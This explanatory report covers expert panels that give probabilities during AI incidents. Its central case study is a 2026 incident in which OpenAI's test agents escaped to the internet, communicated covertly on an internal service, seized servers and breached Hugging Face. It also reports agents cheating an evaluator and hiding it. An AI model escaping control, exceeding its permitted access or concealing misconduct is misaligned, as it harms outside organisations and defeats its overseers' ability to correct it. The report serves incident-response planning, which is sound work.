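# Issuing updated risk judgments during a fast-moving AI incident

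## What a standing risk panel does, and where the idea comes from

A standing risk panel is a group of experts whom a government or company appoints and trains in advance to give probabilities once an incident begins. In each round, the members look at the evidence so far, write down their judgments privately, discuss and revise them, and issue a result. A facilitator runs the round and writes the questions but gives no probabilities. A new round starts when fresh evidence comes in or after a set time. The idea comes from volcanologists, epidemiologists and intelligence officers, who have all had to tell officials how likely a disaster was while it was still developing. Each profession built its own routine for this. Whether those routines carry over to AI is an open question, and there are decent reasons to doubt it.

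The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, offers its members a definition of an AI incident, given by Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. If the harm has not happened but plausibly could, the OECD calls the event an AI hazard. A panel needs both terms because it does most of its work between the two, when something has clearly gone wrong but nobody knows how much harm will follow.

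In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found that the reporting duties in the EU's AI Act and in SB 53, California's law on developers of the most advanced models, mostly begin only after harm has occurred. (One exception in the California law covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls.) A panel that waited for these duties to apply would often start late. Gomez and colleagues also describe harms with no clear start or end date, such as the slow psychological damage that some people suffer from talking to chatbots. A panel can add little in those cases because it is built for events that unfold over hours, days or weeks.

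### Monitoring, judging and deciding

Three jobs go on at once during an incident: monitoring, judging risk, and deciding what to do. People under pressure tend to mix them up. The panel only judges risk. On a volcano, monitoring means reading the seismometers, judging means saying how likely it is that hot ash will reach a certain valley this week, and deciding means choosing whether to evacuate the valley.

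A standing risk panel leaves monitoring to people with access to the instruments or, in an AI incident, the logs. It leaves decisions to officials and executives because a probability alone doesn't determine what to do. A 5% chance of disaster may be enough to justify closing a road but not evacuating a town. That choice depends on the burdens each measure imposes and who bears them, and technical experts have no special authority on those questions. An expert who wants the town evacuated may also be tempted to say 30% instead of 5%, and the panel has to guard against this.

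The split makes the panel one more step at which information can be misperceived. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an analysis of military warning, describes how information passes through people with different roles before it reaches anyone with the power to act, and how misperceptions can enter at many of those points. But the split also lets people find out afterwards whether the monitors missed the signs, the panel misread them, or an official ignored a sound estimate.

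### What the panel's numbers mean

Nobody can rerun an incident a hundred times and count how often it ends badly, so the panel's probability has to be a degree of belief. For example, a member who gives an event a 20% chance should have no preference between a prize that depends on the event happening and the same prize for drawing a red ball at random from a jar of 100 balls, 20 of them red. Two members can look at the same evidence and honestly give different probabilities.

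That does not make the numbers immune to checking. The check is calibration, meaning the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a panel gives 20%, about a fifth should occur. If half of them do, the panel has been far too calm. A single outcome shows very little, since an event with a 20% chance is supposed to happen sometimes, and even a fair number of outcomes leaves a lot of room for luck. Suppose a perfectly calibrated panel gives 20% to each of 25 unrelated events. The expected count is five, but the ordinary arithmetic of chance puts the actual count anywhere from two to eight about 93% of the time. A profession that gets its answers weekly can work through that noise in a season. One that gets an answer every few years cannot. (Calibration is also not the whole of skill, which is why forecasters use scoring rules, formulas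 that grade each probability once the outcome is known.)

A probability also needs a defined event and a horizon, the period it covers. "A 20% chance that it spreads" is useless to an official who does not know what counts as spreading, or by when. If a danger has a steady 2% chance of striking on any given day, the chance that it strikes at least once is about 6% over 72 hours, about 45% over 30 days, and close to certain over a year. Two experts who agree about the danger could therefore end up arguing because one quoted the 72-hour figure and the other the 30-day figure.

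### Three older practices

Volcano observatories watch particular volcanoes with seismometers, gas sensors and ground surveys. When a volcano near people shows unrest, the civil authorities want more than readings, so they turn to a committee of scientists. They ask about a specific place and period, such as how likely an explosion bigger than any so far is in the next six months, or how likely ash flows are to reach a particular town in that time. Scientists traditionally answered in scientific language and relied heavily on words like "unlikely". They first used structured elicitation, a fixed procedure for getting probabilities from experts and combining them, in a volcanic crisis in the 1990s, during the eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. Small collapses and ash falls may let the committee check its probabilities every few weeks, while the huge explosion people fear may never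 happen. But eruptions can last for years, which gives a committee time to improve its judgments.

Epidemic modelling groups answer to health ministries and public-health agencies, which ask how many cases, hospital admissions and deaths to expect, usually over the next one to four weeks. During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of American teams sent such forecasts to a shared hub every week, and in Britain a committee of academic modellers did similar work for the government's scientific advisers. Officials also ask what would happen under a particular policy, such as closing schools. The answer is a projection, which holds only if the assumed policy goes ahead, and people have often mistaken projections for forecasts and then mocked them for failing. Of the three professions, epidemic modelling gets by far the best feedback, because modellers can compare a new count with last month's forecast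 every week, even if hospitals and registries later correct the count.

Intelligence warning staffs have the hardest version of the task. Patton's *The Monitoring of War Indicators* describes the American system during the Cold War. The Director of Central Intelligence and the board of agency chiefs asked a Watch Committee of senior officers, with a permanent staff of 25, whether the Soviet Union or its allies were preparing to attack. The committee normally met once a week but could meet daily in a crisis. Its staff worked from its own prewritten lists of indicators, observable signs such as the steps an army must take before it can fight. The staff could almost never check its judgments against outcomes, because surprise attacks are rare and a warning that works may prevent the attack that would have confirmed it. That may be why Proctor (2024), writing at the US National Intelligence University,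 still found little agreement among the intelligence agencies on what warning is.

Davis, in *Strategic Warning*, draws a useful distinction between tactical warning, which is meant to detect a specific threat in time to stop or weaken it, and strategic warning, which describes dangers more broadly so that officials can prepare. An AI incident panel's work is closer to tactical warning, whereas most of the numbers that experts now put on AI risk are strategic.

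### Surveys and models made in advance

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method over three rounds, with experts seeing one another's answers before answering again. The experts thought that if governments and companies carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. According to the project's public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. It would be hard to settle with a yes or no, on a fixed date, whether that last kind of harm had occurred.

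This may not matter much for setting priorities, but it does matter during an incident, and so does the time horizon. A 10% chance over five years, spread evenly, is about a one in 5,800 chance for any given 72 hours. That is a reasonable estimate for an ordinary day, but it is close to worthless on the day an AI system is found on servers where it shouldn't be.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks into four parts: how many groups attack, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to get through every step, and how much damage a success does. To use made-up figures, if ten groups each made five attempts a year, 4% of attempts succeeded, and each success caused $2 million in damage, the expected loss would be $4 million a year. Murray and colleagues use ranges instead of single figures.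 They first estimate each part for attackers with little or no help from AI, then ask experts how far a model's test scores should shift the estimates, and combine the results using thousands of random draws. This produces an estimate of the form "an X% chance of more than $Y in damage a year", which can inform the choice to develop or release a model.

Such a model is slow to build, and it describes a typical year. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, concludes that most current risk models are snapshots, with one likely line of attack against one assumed defence. Real attacks can run for hours, days or weeks while both sides adjust. The paper adds that expert elicitation takes a lot of time and money. These limits are acceptable in work meant to guide a release next quarter or a budget next year. Such surveys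 and models are slow because they aim for coverage and aren't due within hours. A panel can still use a risk model's list of steps, worked out in calm conditions, as a source of questions when an incident starts.

### Where the comparison with AI may fail

The scientists on Montserrat could look up how long 167 earlier eruptions of the same type had lasted, on average about five years, but a panel judging AI risk has no such record. Jackson and colleagues point out that the catastrophes in question have not happened and that near misses are poorly documented. They warn that experts struggle to give informed judgments when they have no past data to calibrate on.

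In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments work out what the state must be able to do across many different scenarios, without giving the likelier ones more weight. This would supplement existing preparations, which mostly rank risks by likelihood and impact. They note that expert timelines for AI differ by orders of magnitude, and that plans made for the expected disaster can fail when a different one occurs. Influenza, for example, topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the country's preparations did not allow for a virus like the one that causes COVID-19, which people could pass on without symptoms.

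This is persuasive as advice on what to build years ahead. It has less force against a panel, because by the time a panel meets, some scenario has arrived and somebody has to choose that day which of those abilities to use. Somebody might be able to forecast an incident three days out, but that claim needs its own evidence, since it doesn't follow from the claim that nobody can forecast AI five years out.

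A panel may also be too slow for a fast-moving incident. Gomez and colleagues cite an episode in which the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. Harm at that rate may leave too little time for a round of private judgment, discussion and revision. The Watch Committee's record is somewhat encouraging, since it occasionally got a conclusion to the White House less than an hour after being summoned. Patton credits its weekly routine, which had accustomed members to working out small disagreements together. A panel that meets only in emergencies would not have that habit.

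A danger may also react to forecasts or to the defenders' actions. Forecasts don't affect a volcano, but in an epidemic some people respond to a grim forecast by staying at home, which can help to make it wrong. An army that learns which of its movements the other side is counting can hide them. In an AI incident, human attackers will certainly adapt to the defence. An AI system acting on its own might also change course when defenders cut off its access, or if it can read what they have published about it. If so, the panel may have to state which response each probability assumes, and may have to keep some of its work secret.

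The last doubt is whether a panel could get the evidence it needs. An observatory owns its seismometers, but in an AI incident the best evidence usually sits with private firms, and often no single firm has all of it. As Gomez and colleagues observe, a developer may see its model give dangerous help but not the harm that follows outside its own systems. Reporting rules help only partly, because their deadlines can be too long for a panel working on a 72-hour horizon. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours where there is imminent danger of death, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's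 SB 53*. Without a right to see company logs, a panel might do no better than a well-read outsider. Even that right would help only once a company knew that it was involved. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI traced the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to its own agents four days after Hugging Face had made the breach public.

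## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and what a panel could have known

In July 2026 several hundred AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face. (Agents are AI models that work through long tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser.) OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was using the agents to test how well its models could hack. It had turned off some of their usual safeguards and put them on computers that should have had no internet connection. The agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to the test, though nobody had told them to attack it.

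The incident is a fair test of the idea of a standing panel, because the two companies have since published enough to work out who had which evidence on which date.

### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The rest come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
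|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent stuck on an impossible task tries to reach the internet and fails | Apparently nobody |
| 12–13 May | Agents start leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service | Apparently nobody |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet | One team at OpenAI, which saw some of this at about the time |
| 26–27 June | Agents take control of the shared service, and a monitoring tool raises an alert | On-call staff at OpenAI, who advise that the test need not stop |
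| 4–7 July | The agents' activity knocks out the service. OpenAI repairs it and restarts its tests | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 8–13 July | Agents get out again and break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion around the end of this period |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | Everyone knows that AI agents did it, but not whose |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to agents loose in its own systems | OpenAI, which sees no link to Hugging Face |
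| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find the link | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | Everyone |

The on-call staff who handled the alert of 27 June traced it to the hacking test and saw that the agents were using the shared service as a message board. Eight days later, responders to a second alert found that the agents had taken over the service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders handling the second alert did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. The evidence was therefore split among OpenAI's own staff before a second company was involved.

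Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed and failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. But the danger was less obvious at the time. On 27 June, staff were looking at a hacking test that had produced what looked like hacking, so there was an obvious innocent explanation. A panel shown only that alert might well have given a low probability of serious trouble, and might have been justified in doing so. Taken together, the message board, the internet access in May and the June alert were much more worrying.

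This part of the record also relies mostly on OpenAI's own account. The company asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but Fortune reported that it asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes both earlier alerts and the two days in which OpenAI worked out what had happened.

The scale and speed of the attack would have been a problem for any panel. METR counted roughly 700 agents that directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. In one stage, the agents went from a single foothold to full control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). A panel that needed a day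 to assemble would have missed that entire stage.

The lead-up was slow, though. The agents first reached the internet 46 days before they first got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and the June alert came 14 days before that. A panel could have held several unhurried rounds in the weeks before the break-in if anyone had convened one. An incident may build for weeks at the developer even if the victim sees it unfold in hours.

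### One event or two

From 16 to 20 July, each company had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events, which it had analysed with an AI model in hours instead of the usual days. It knew that AI agents had carried out the whole attack, but not which model powered them, and it had reported the attack to the police. OpenAI had the agents, but when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it did so only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July it found agents loose in its own systems, but still had no reason to connect them with the Hugging Face breach in the news.

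OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered the link between OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach almost by accident. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials while dealing with its own breach, and had also come across the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its investigation. That same day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still reported that Hugging Face had not publicly attributed the attack.

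Officials therefore most needed to judge that week whether the two events were the same incident. If they were separate, Hugging Face had an unknown attacker who might return, and OpenAI had an embarrassing internal problem. If they were the same, the attack came from a test that somebody could switch off. That test was still running on 19 July, when the agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

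An example with made-up numbers shows how fast a panel's estimate could have changed. Suppose that on 19 July a panel with access to both companies put the chance of a single event, rather than two, at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Then OpenAI finds the credentials. The panel judges this 30 times as likely if there was one event as if there were two, so the odds become 30 to 9, or 77%. The ratio would be higher if the credentials had not been exposed on the public internet, where OpenAI's agents could have collected them without being the intruders. Next, Hugging Face reports that it has already cancelled two of the same credentials and has seen OpenAI's server name. If the panel judges that, given what it already knows, to be 50 times as likely under a single event, the odds become 1,500 to 9, or above 99%.

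Expert discussion would have contributed very little to that work, since most of it came from one exchange between the companies. But a panel could have made that exchange happen sooner. Hugging Face had said on 16 July that the attackers' software looked like a security-research tool. Few organisations run such tools with very capable models, and even a 10% chance that one of them had lost control of a test would have justified asking all of them to check their logs that afternoon. A facilitator trusted by both companies could also have compared their lists of stolen credentials and suspicious server names without either publishing anything.

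Neither company published a probability in July. Hugging Face wrote that it was still assessing whether the breach had affected customer data. When OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement, it called its findings preliminary, and a week later it wrote that it had "not seen evidence of broader impact" on some other services that its agents had used. That leaves open how hard the company had looked and how likely it thought it was to find more. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), a machine-written entry on an incident monitor, categorized the event and explained why. Forecasting websites may have run questions on the incident, but neither company referred to any in its July statements.

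### What the UN's standing panel produced

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was the closest thing to a standing panel that examined the incident. The General Assembly established the 40-member panel, which, according to the United Nations, will issue regular assessments and thematic briefs as AI changes. Its first brief, about this incident, came out on 21 September, exactly two months after OpenAI's announcement, and was still an "advance unedited version".

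According to UNECA's press release *Key risk factors for AI loss of control came together* (2026), the panel found that stopping these agents gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable ones. The panel thought the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards were advancing more slowly than capabilities. It was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said that all three had now occurred together in a real system.

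The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, contains no forecast. According to its summary page, it does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, and it reviews options from fields such as aviation and nuclear power without recommending any. Declining to put a number on human extinction is defensible, but the panel could have answered smaller questions that could be checked later, such as whether another developer's agents would break into an outside organisation before the end of the year. Two months is quick for a panel set up to assess science for governments, but far too slow for an incident whose decisive part lasted about two weeks.

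Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticize the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They ask why the panel chose this case over other incidents and why it treated the case as a problem of agents. They argue that the system did what its makers had built it to do. In their account, OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weakly enforced, so the agents took harmful shortcuts. They favor holding companies liable over doing more technical research on alignment. They also object to the panel's "structural opacity".

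The two sides are closer than the title suggests, since the panel itself put poor security first among the lessons. Still, the disagreement would matter to a forecasting panel asked, just after OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July, how likely another escape was. A member who saw an ordinary security hole would have lowered the estimate, because the hole was closed. One who thought that persistent agents with impossible tasks would keep finding holes would have left it high, and would have been right. The critics could fairly reply that a careful company would not have restarted the tests. The complaint about opacity would also be more serious for a panel that issues numbers, since outsiders cannot tell from a bare 20% who chose it or why.

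### Which reports could reach a panel

A panel needs evidence while an incident is still going on, and current reporting duties mostly do not supply it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, distinguishes incident reporting from incident response in *Information sharing, incident reporting and incident response*, its slides for a May 2026 workshop. Incident reporting happens after the event, and information flows one way, typically from companies to authorities. Incident response happens in real time, and information flows in both directions.

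The EU has the broadest reporting duty. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, but it is unclear whether it had to, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, and the attack arguably caused none of these. European Commission guidance also counts cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding.

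Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October, three months after the attack, that the AI Office had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's first documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Models from Anthropic, a rival developer, had got into three outside organisations in a separate incident. Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) notes that the AI Office had held enforcement powers only since 2 August, and that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption excludes testing altogether. Reports may also reach Brussels late. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* covers another case, in which OpenAI's agents took over a disused website in the spring to pass messages. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report but would not say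 when.

California's SB 53 is a poorer source for a panel because few events count as a "critical safety incident". Gomez and colleagues report that, where harm has occurred, an incident must have killed or badly hurt more than 50 people, or destroyed property worth over $1 billion. They add that even the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, counts only if death, injury or property damage follows. Neither company's account of the Hugging Face attack describes harm near the 50-person or $1 billion threshold.

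The remaining exception is for models that deceive their developers. LawAI, a legal research group, considered a similar trigger and found it arguable that the incident met it. The test was designed to measure hacking skill on a set task, not to elicit an attack on a real company, so the attack may not be exempt just because it happened during a test. But deception is hard to define when it depends on an AI agent's intentions, and the public reports available to LawAI did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their efforts. The UN panel later wrote that agents in OpenAI's training and tests had cheated an evaluator and tried to conceal it, which slightly strengthens the argument that the exception applies.

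As of 30 November, Fischer and Presta judged that no escape by AI agents had clearly met the reporting threshold in state law. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027, with a reporting deadline of 72 hours rather than California's usual 15 days. But they use essentially the same definition, so they probably wouldn't cover the Hugging Face attack either. No federal law clearly requires such reports. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found in September that the White House's framework for advanced models had no public standard for reporting incidents. Six large companies, including OpenAI, have since signed a White House accord that commits them to layers of controls and audits.

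Companies can be very slow to disclose incidents when the decision is left to them. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and waited a month before emailing the government at a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. OpenAI has since apologised to Australia and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of finishing its investigation first.

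A panel works from preliminary findings, and none of these laws secures them in time. For now, the most realistic way to get them is probably an agreement that companies sign before an incident, giving the facilitator a contact among their incident responders and a right to unfinished evidence in return for confidentiality. Companies will resist this. Gomez and colleagues point out that, before harm occurs, developers can see almost everything and have the least incentive to report it.

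### What should wake the panel

Somebody also has to decide which events deserve a panel at all. Gomez and colleagues built a test for a related decision, whether an AI incident calls for an international response. It runs through eight criteria in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as they may for military uses?
3. Did it involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, the theft of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control? If so, it goes straight to the top, with or without proof of harm.
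4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assessors judge the group as a whole.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it?
6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
7. Has it done permanent damage that spreads across borders?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

The test has three possible results: "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer help) and "discard". The researchers applied it to ten incidents, asking at each step what evidence was available at different times, and then changed details to see when the result would flip. Five incidents resulted in "escalate": a state-backed spying campaign, the mass production of fake sexual images, psychological harm from chatbots, and two Russian propaganda operations. Two resulted in "alert". The other three resulted in "discard": an alleged poison plot in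 which nobody had confirmed a role for AI, a military targeting case, and a school shooting in which OpenAI had allegedly failed to pass on a warning.

The test worked best on sudden, severe incidents with a clear AI cause. It worked less well on the fake images and the psychological harm, because no single image or conversation was serious enough. Both reached "escalate" only after the fourth criterion grouped the separate cases. Even then, neither reached "severe" in any category of harm on the written scale, so the assessors seem to have relied on their overall judgment. That approach is sensible, but other assessors might reach a different answer.

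Gomez and colleagues conclude that current laws systematically miss incidents. They infer this from how the laws are written, since they did not measure a miss rate and could not have done so from ten hand-picked cases. The EU and California rules usually require confirmed harm, assess incidents one at a time, and set thresholds that are either too vague to test or too high to capture moderate harm. The EU's rules for financial firms are better because firms must count computer failures with a shared cause together, and the thresholds include figures such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption. The argument that the laws miss incidents is convincing, but the study cannot show how often the test would raise a false alarm, because all ten cases were already notable.

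The study predates the Hugging Face attack, but its third criterion fits the attack well. OpenAI's staff could have argued by 26 May that the company had lost control of some agents, and by 5 July this would have been hard to deny. An outsider reading Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July could not have told whether the attack came from a runaway test or a criminal gang with a good model. Similarly, one of the study's two alerts concerned a coding agent that had publicly attacked a programmer for rejecting its work, and nobody had identified the agent's operator or model.

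Loss of control over an AI system should be enough to activate a panel, even without proof of harm. The World Health Organization similarly requires countries to notify it of a single case of diseases such as smallpox. A second alert with the same root cause within, say, 30 days should also be enough, even if staff explained the first one away. That rule would have activated a panel on 5 July. When any organisation reports an attack by AI agents of unknown origin, every developer in the arrangement should have to search its logs within a day and tell the facilitator what it finds. Indicators agreed in advance can make these rules more precise.

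On-call staff should be able to convene the panel without a manager's permission. On 27 June they had to decide whether to stop an expensive test, and it is easy to see why they didn't. Asking for a second opinion is a much smaller step. To keep it small, the facilitator and perhaps three members should take a first look within an hour or two and call the rest only if they are worried.

A sensitive trigger for waking the panel makes financial sense. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a first look costs $5,000 in people's time and that an early judgment saves an average of $1 million when the incident is serious. Waking the panel is then worth the money whenever the chance of a serious incident is above 0.5%, which allows up to 199 false alarms for every real one. In practice the panel can tolerate fewer, because people who are repeatedly woken for nothing stop paying attention.

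The panel also needs a rule for when to stand down. Members should first agree that the cause of the trouble is gone, and a repair alone should not be enough. A panel that stood down when OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July would have done so one day before the agents got out again.

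## Turning an incident into questions with answers

Once the panel members have been woken, the facilitator has to write their questions. Officials will usually have supplied one already, most often some version of "is it contained?" A panel can't put a useful probability on that. If one member takes "contained" to mean that the intruders have lost their access, and another takes it to mean that they haven't spread any further, both could answer 70% and still disagree about the incident.

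Agreeing on a definition can take longer than an incident allows. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes a planning session at which American officers tried to define "unambiguous warning". After more than 90 minutes they were still arguing, and more bitterly than before. A facilitator should therefore prepare questions in advance, with the definitions settled and blanks for the names and dates.

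### What a usable question contains

Sparks and Aspinall's *Volcanic Activity* distinguishes predictions from forecasts. A prediction treats an event as inevitable within certain time limits. Icelandic scientists made one in 2000, when borehole instruments in central Iceland showed the same pattern as in Mount Hekla's previous eruption. The scientists told the national radio station that the volcano would erupt in 20 minutes, and they were right to within two minutes. A forecast gives only the likelihood of a specific event in a given period. An AI incident panel will almost always be forecasting. Each of its questions needs a defined event, a time period, a named source that will settle the answer, and a stated assumption about what the responders will do.

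*Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*, by Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues, describes the five-level alert scheme that they introduced in May 1991 for Mount Pinatubo, a Philippine volcano that had been quiet for about 500 years. Their definition of level 5, "eruption in progress", was too broad. They meant a large explosive eruption but didn't say so, and in early June a dome of lava began to ooze from the volcano, which was technically an eruption. The same thing happened a year later, and this time the alert stayed at level 5 for almost five months while local people could see nothing going on. The scientists think this probably lost them some of the trust they had earned. Their revised scheme reserved level 5 for hazardous explosions, with flows of hot ash or an ash column reaching at least 6 km above sea level.

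The scientists had trouble with the horizon too. They defined Level 4 as "eruption possible within 24 hours", meaning that they could no longer rule one out. Journalists took it as a prediction and complained when 24 hours passed without an eruption. One military commander thought it gave him 24 hours to evacuate. The scientists later changed the wording to "hours to days". That was sensible for a public alert, but a panel should keep the exact horizon and attach a probability to it, because nobody can say when "hours to days" is over.

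The source should be a particular person or record, preferably not a company that would be embarrassed by the answer. Intrusions are often discovered late, so the question also needs a settlement date after the horizon ends, when the facilitator decides the answer from the evidence available by then. If the facilitator settled the question as soon as the horizon ended, a break-in that nobody had noticed yet would count as a "no".

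### An invented incident

The following incident and all its numbers are invented. A developer's AI agents appear on an outside company's systems without its permission. The company cancels every password and key it knows the agents have used. This section calls that moment "first containment". Officials ask whether the incident is contained, and the facilitator replaces their question with three others.

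| Question | Who settles it | Panel's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Will the agents still have access to the company's systems after first containment? | Independent investigators, from the company's logs | 0.5 |
| If so, will they get into another organisation's systems? | That organisation, in writing to the facilitator | 0.4 |
| If they do, will they disrupt an essential service? | The regulator of that service | 0.1 |

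All three questions cover the 72 hours after first containment, and the facilitator settles them 30 days later. "Access" and "get into" mean running at least one command, so a failed login doesn't count. "Disrupt" means the public loses a service such as hospital care, electricity or emergency calls for an hour or more. The questions assume that the company sticks to its current plan and that the developer leaves its other agents running.

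The chance that the agents keep their access and reach another organisation is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.20. The chance that they do both and also disrupt an essential service is 0.20 × 0.1, or 0.02. Officials who asked one question now have three estimates: a 50% chance that the first containment failed, a 20% chance that the agents spread, and a 2% chance that the public loses a service.

The second and third questions are easy to misread. The 0.4 applies only if the agents have kept their access, and agents that survive a first attempt to remove them are probably more capable than average. A member who answers for agents in general will tend to give too low a number.

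### Event trees

Those three questions form a small event tree, a diagram that splits an outcome into successive steps and gives each step a probability, given that the earlier ones have happened. Volcanologists have used event trees since the early 1980s. *Constructing event trees for volcanic crises* (Newhall and Hoblitt, 2002) describes a general version with nine steps, from the first unrest to the death of a particular person. Its example uses an imaginary volcano and a man called Juan, who lives in a town 10 km north of it.

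| Step | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The volcano becomes restless | 1 | It already has |
| Rising magma is the cause | 0.5 | Early readings, and largely a guess |
| The magma erupts | 0.5 | The volcano's history |
| The eruption is moderately explosive | 0.15 | The volcano's history |
| It produces a flow of hot ash | 0.9 | Nearly all its eruptions of that size do |
| The flow heads north | 0.3 | The crater rim is lower on the west side |
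| The flow reaches the town | 0.2 | Distances that flows have travelled elsewhere |
| Juan is there | 0.5 | A warning has an even chance of reaching him in time |
| The flow kills him | 0.95 | Hardly anyone survives one |

The product is about one in a thousand, roughly the yearly risk of death in a dangerous job such as logging. It covers only hot ash from a moderate eruption. Juan's full risk also includes smaller and larger eruptions and the other ways a volcano can kill him.

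The third step accounts for past false alarms. In 400 years of records the volcano has erupted eight times, so the chance in an ordinary year is 2%. Another eight times, magma rose and then stopped. Rising magma has therefore led to an eruption in 8 of 16 cases, so knowing that it is rising lifts the chance from 2% to 50%. If it had stopped 72 times instead of eight, the chance would be 10%. An AI panel has no comparable record, so most of the probabilities on its branches will be judgments, like the guess about whether magma is the cause.

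Newhall and Hoblitt tested how much such judgments can affect the answer. The result changed by more than a factor of ten when they deliberately pushed their estimates up or down, but usually stayed within a factor of ten when they kept to assumptions they thought likely. Loggers and safety officials at Mount St. Helens told the geologists that they could accept that much uncertainty, and that any number from a geologist would be better than one they made up themselves.

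Scientists used a forerunner of this tree at Pinatubo in 1991. On 17 May, four weeks before the great eruption, they showed it to the head of Philippine civil defence and the commanders of Clark Air Base, an American base on the east side of the volcano. The tree covered only one danger, hot ash flowing east, over one year. Its branches dealt with whether the magma would erupt, how big the eruption would be, which way the ash would flow and how far it would get. The scientists estimated about a 3% chance that the flows would reach the base and kill thousands of people, but warned that this could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, giving a range of 0.3% to 30%.

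The officers immediately saw 3% as unacceptable, and 14,500 people left the base on 10 June. The tree may not deserve credit for the evacuation. Punongbayan and colleagues write that they don't know how, or whether, anybody used it in later decisions, and by then the volcano's activity was also a fairly strong reason to leave. The scientists updated the tree on the day of the evacuation, too late for it to matter. They also worried that the numbers made them seem to understand the volcano better than they did.

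Event trees have remained popular partly because they are quick to use. Newhall and Pallister (2014), in *Using multiple data sets to populate probabilistic volcanic event trees*, report using them in crises where a more formal elicitation was impossible. They found that the trees focused discussion and helped scientists agree on what was happening underground and how uncertain they were. A tree also records what nobody knows yet, according to *Guidelines for volcano-observatory operations during crises*, which came out of a 2019 meeting of observatories.

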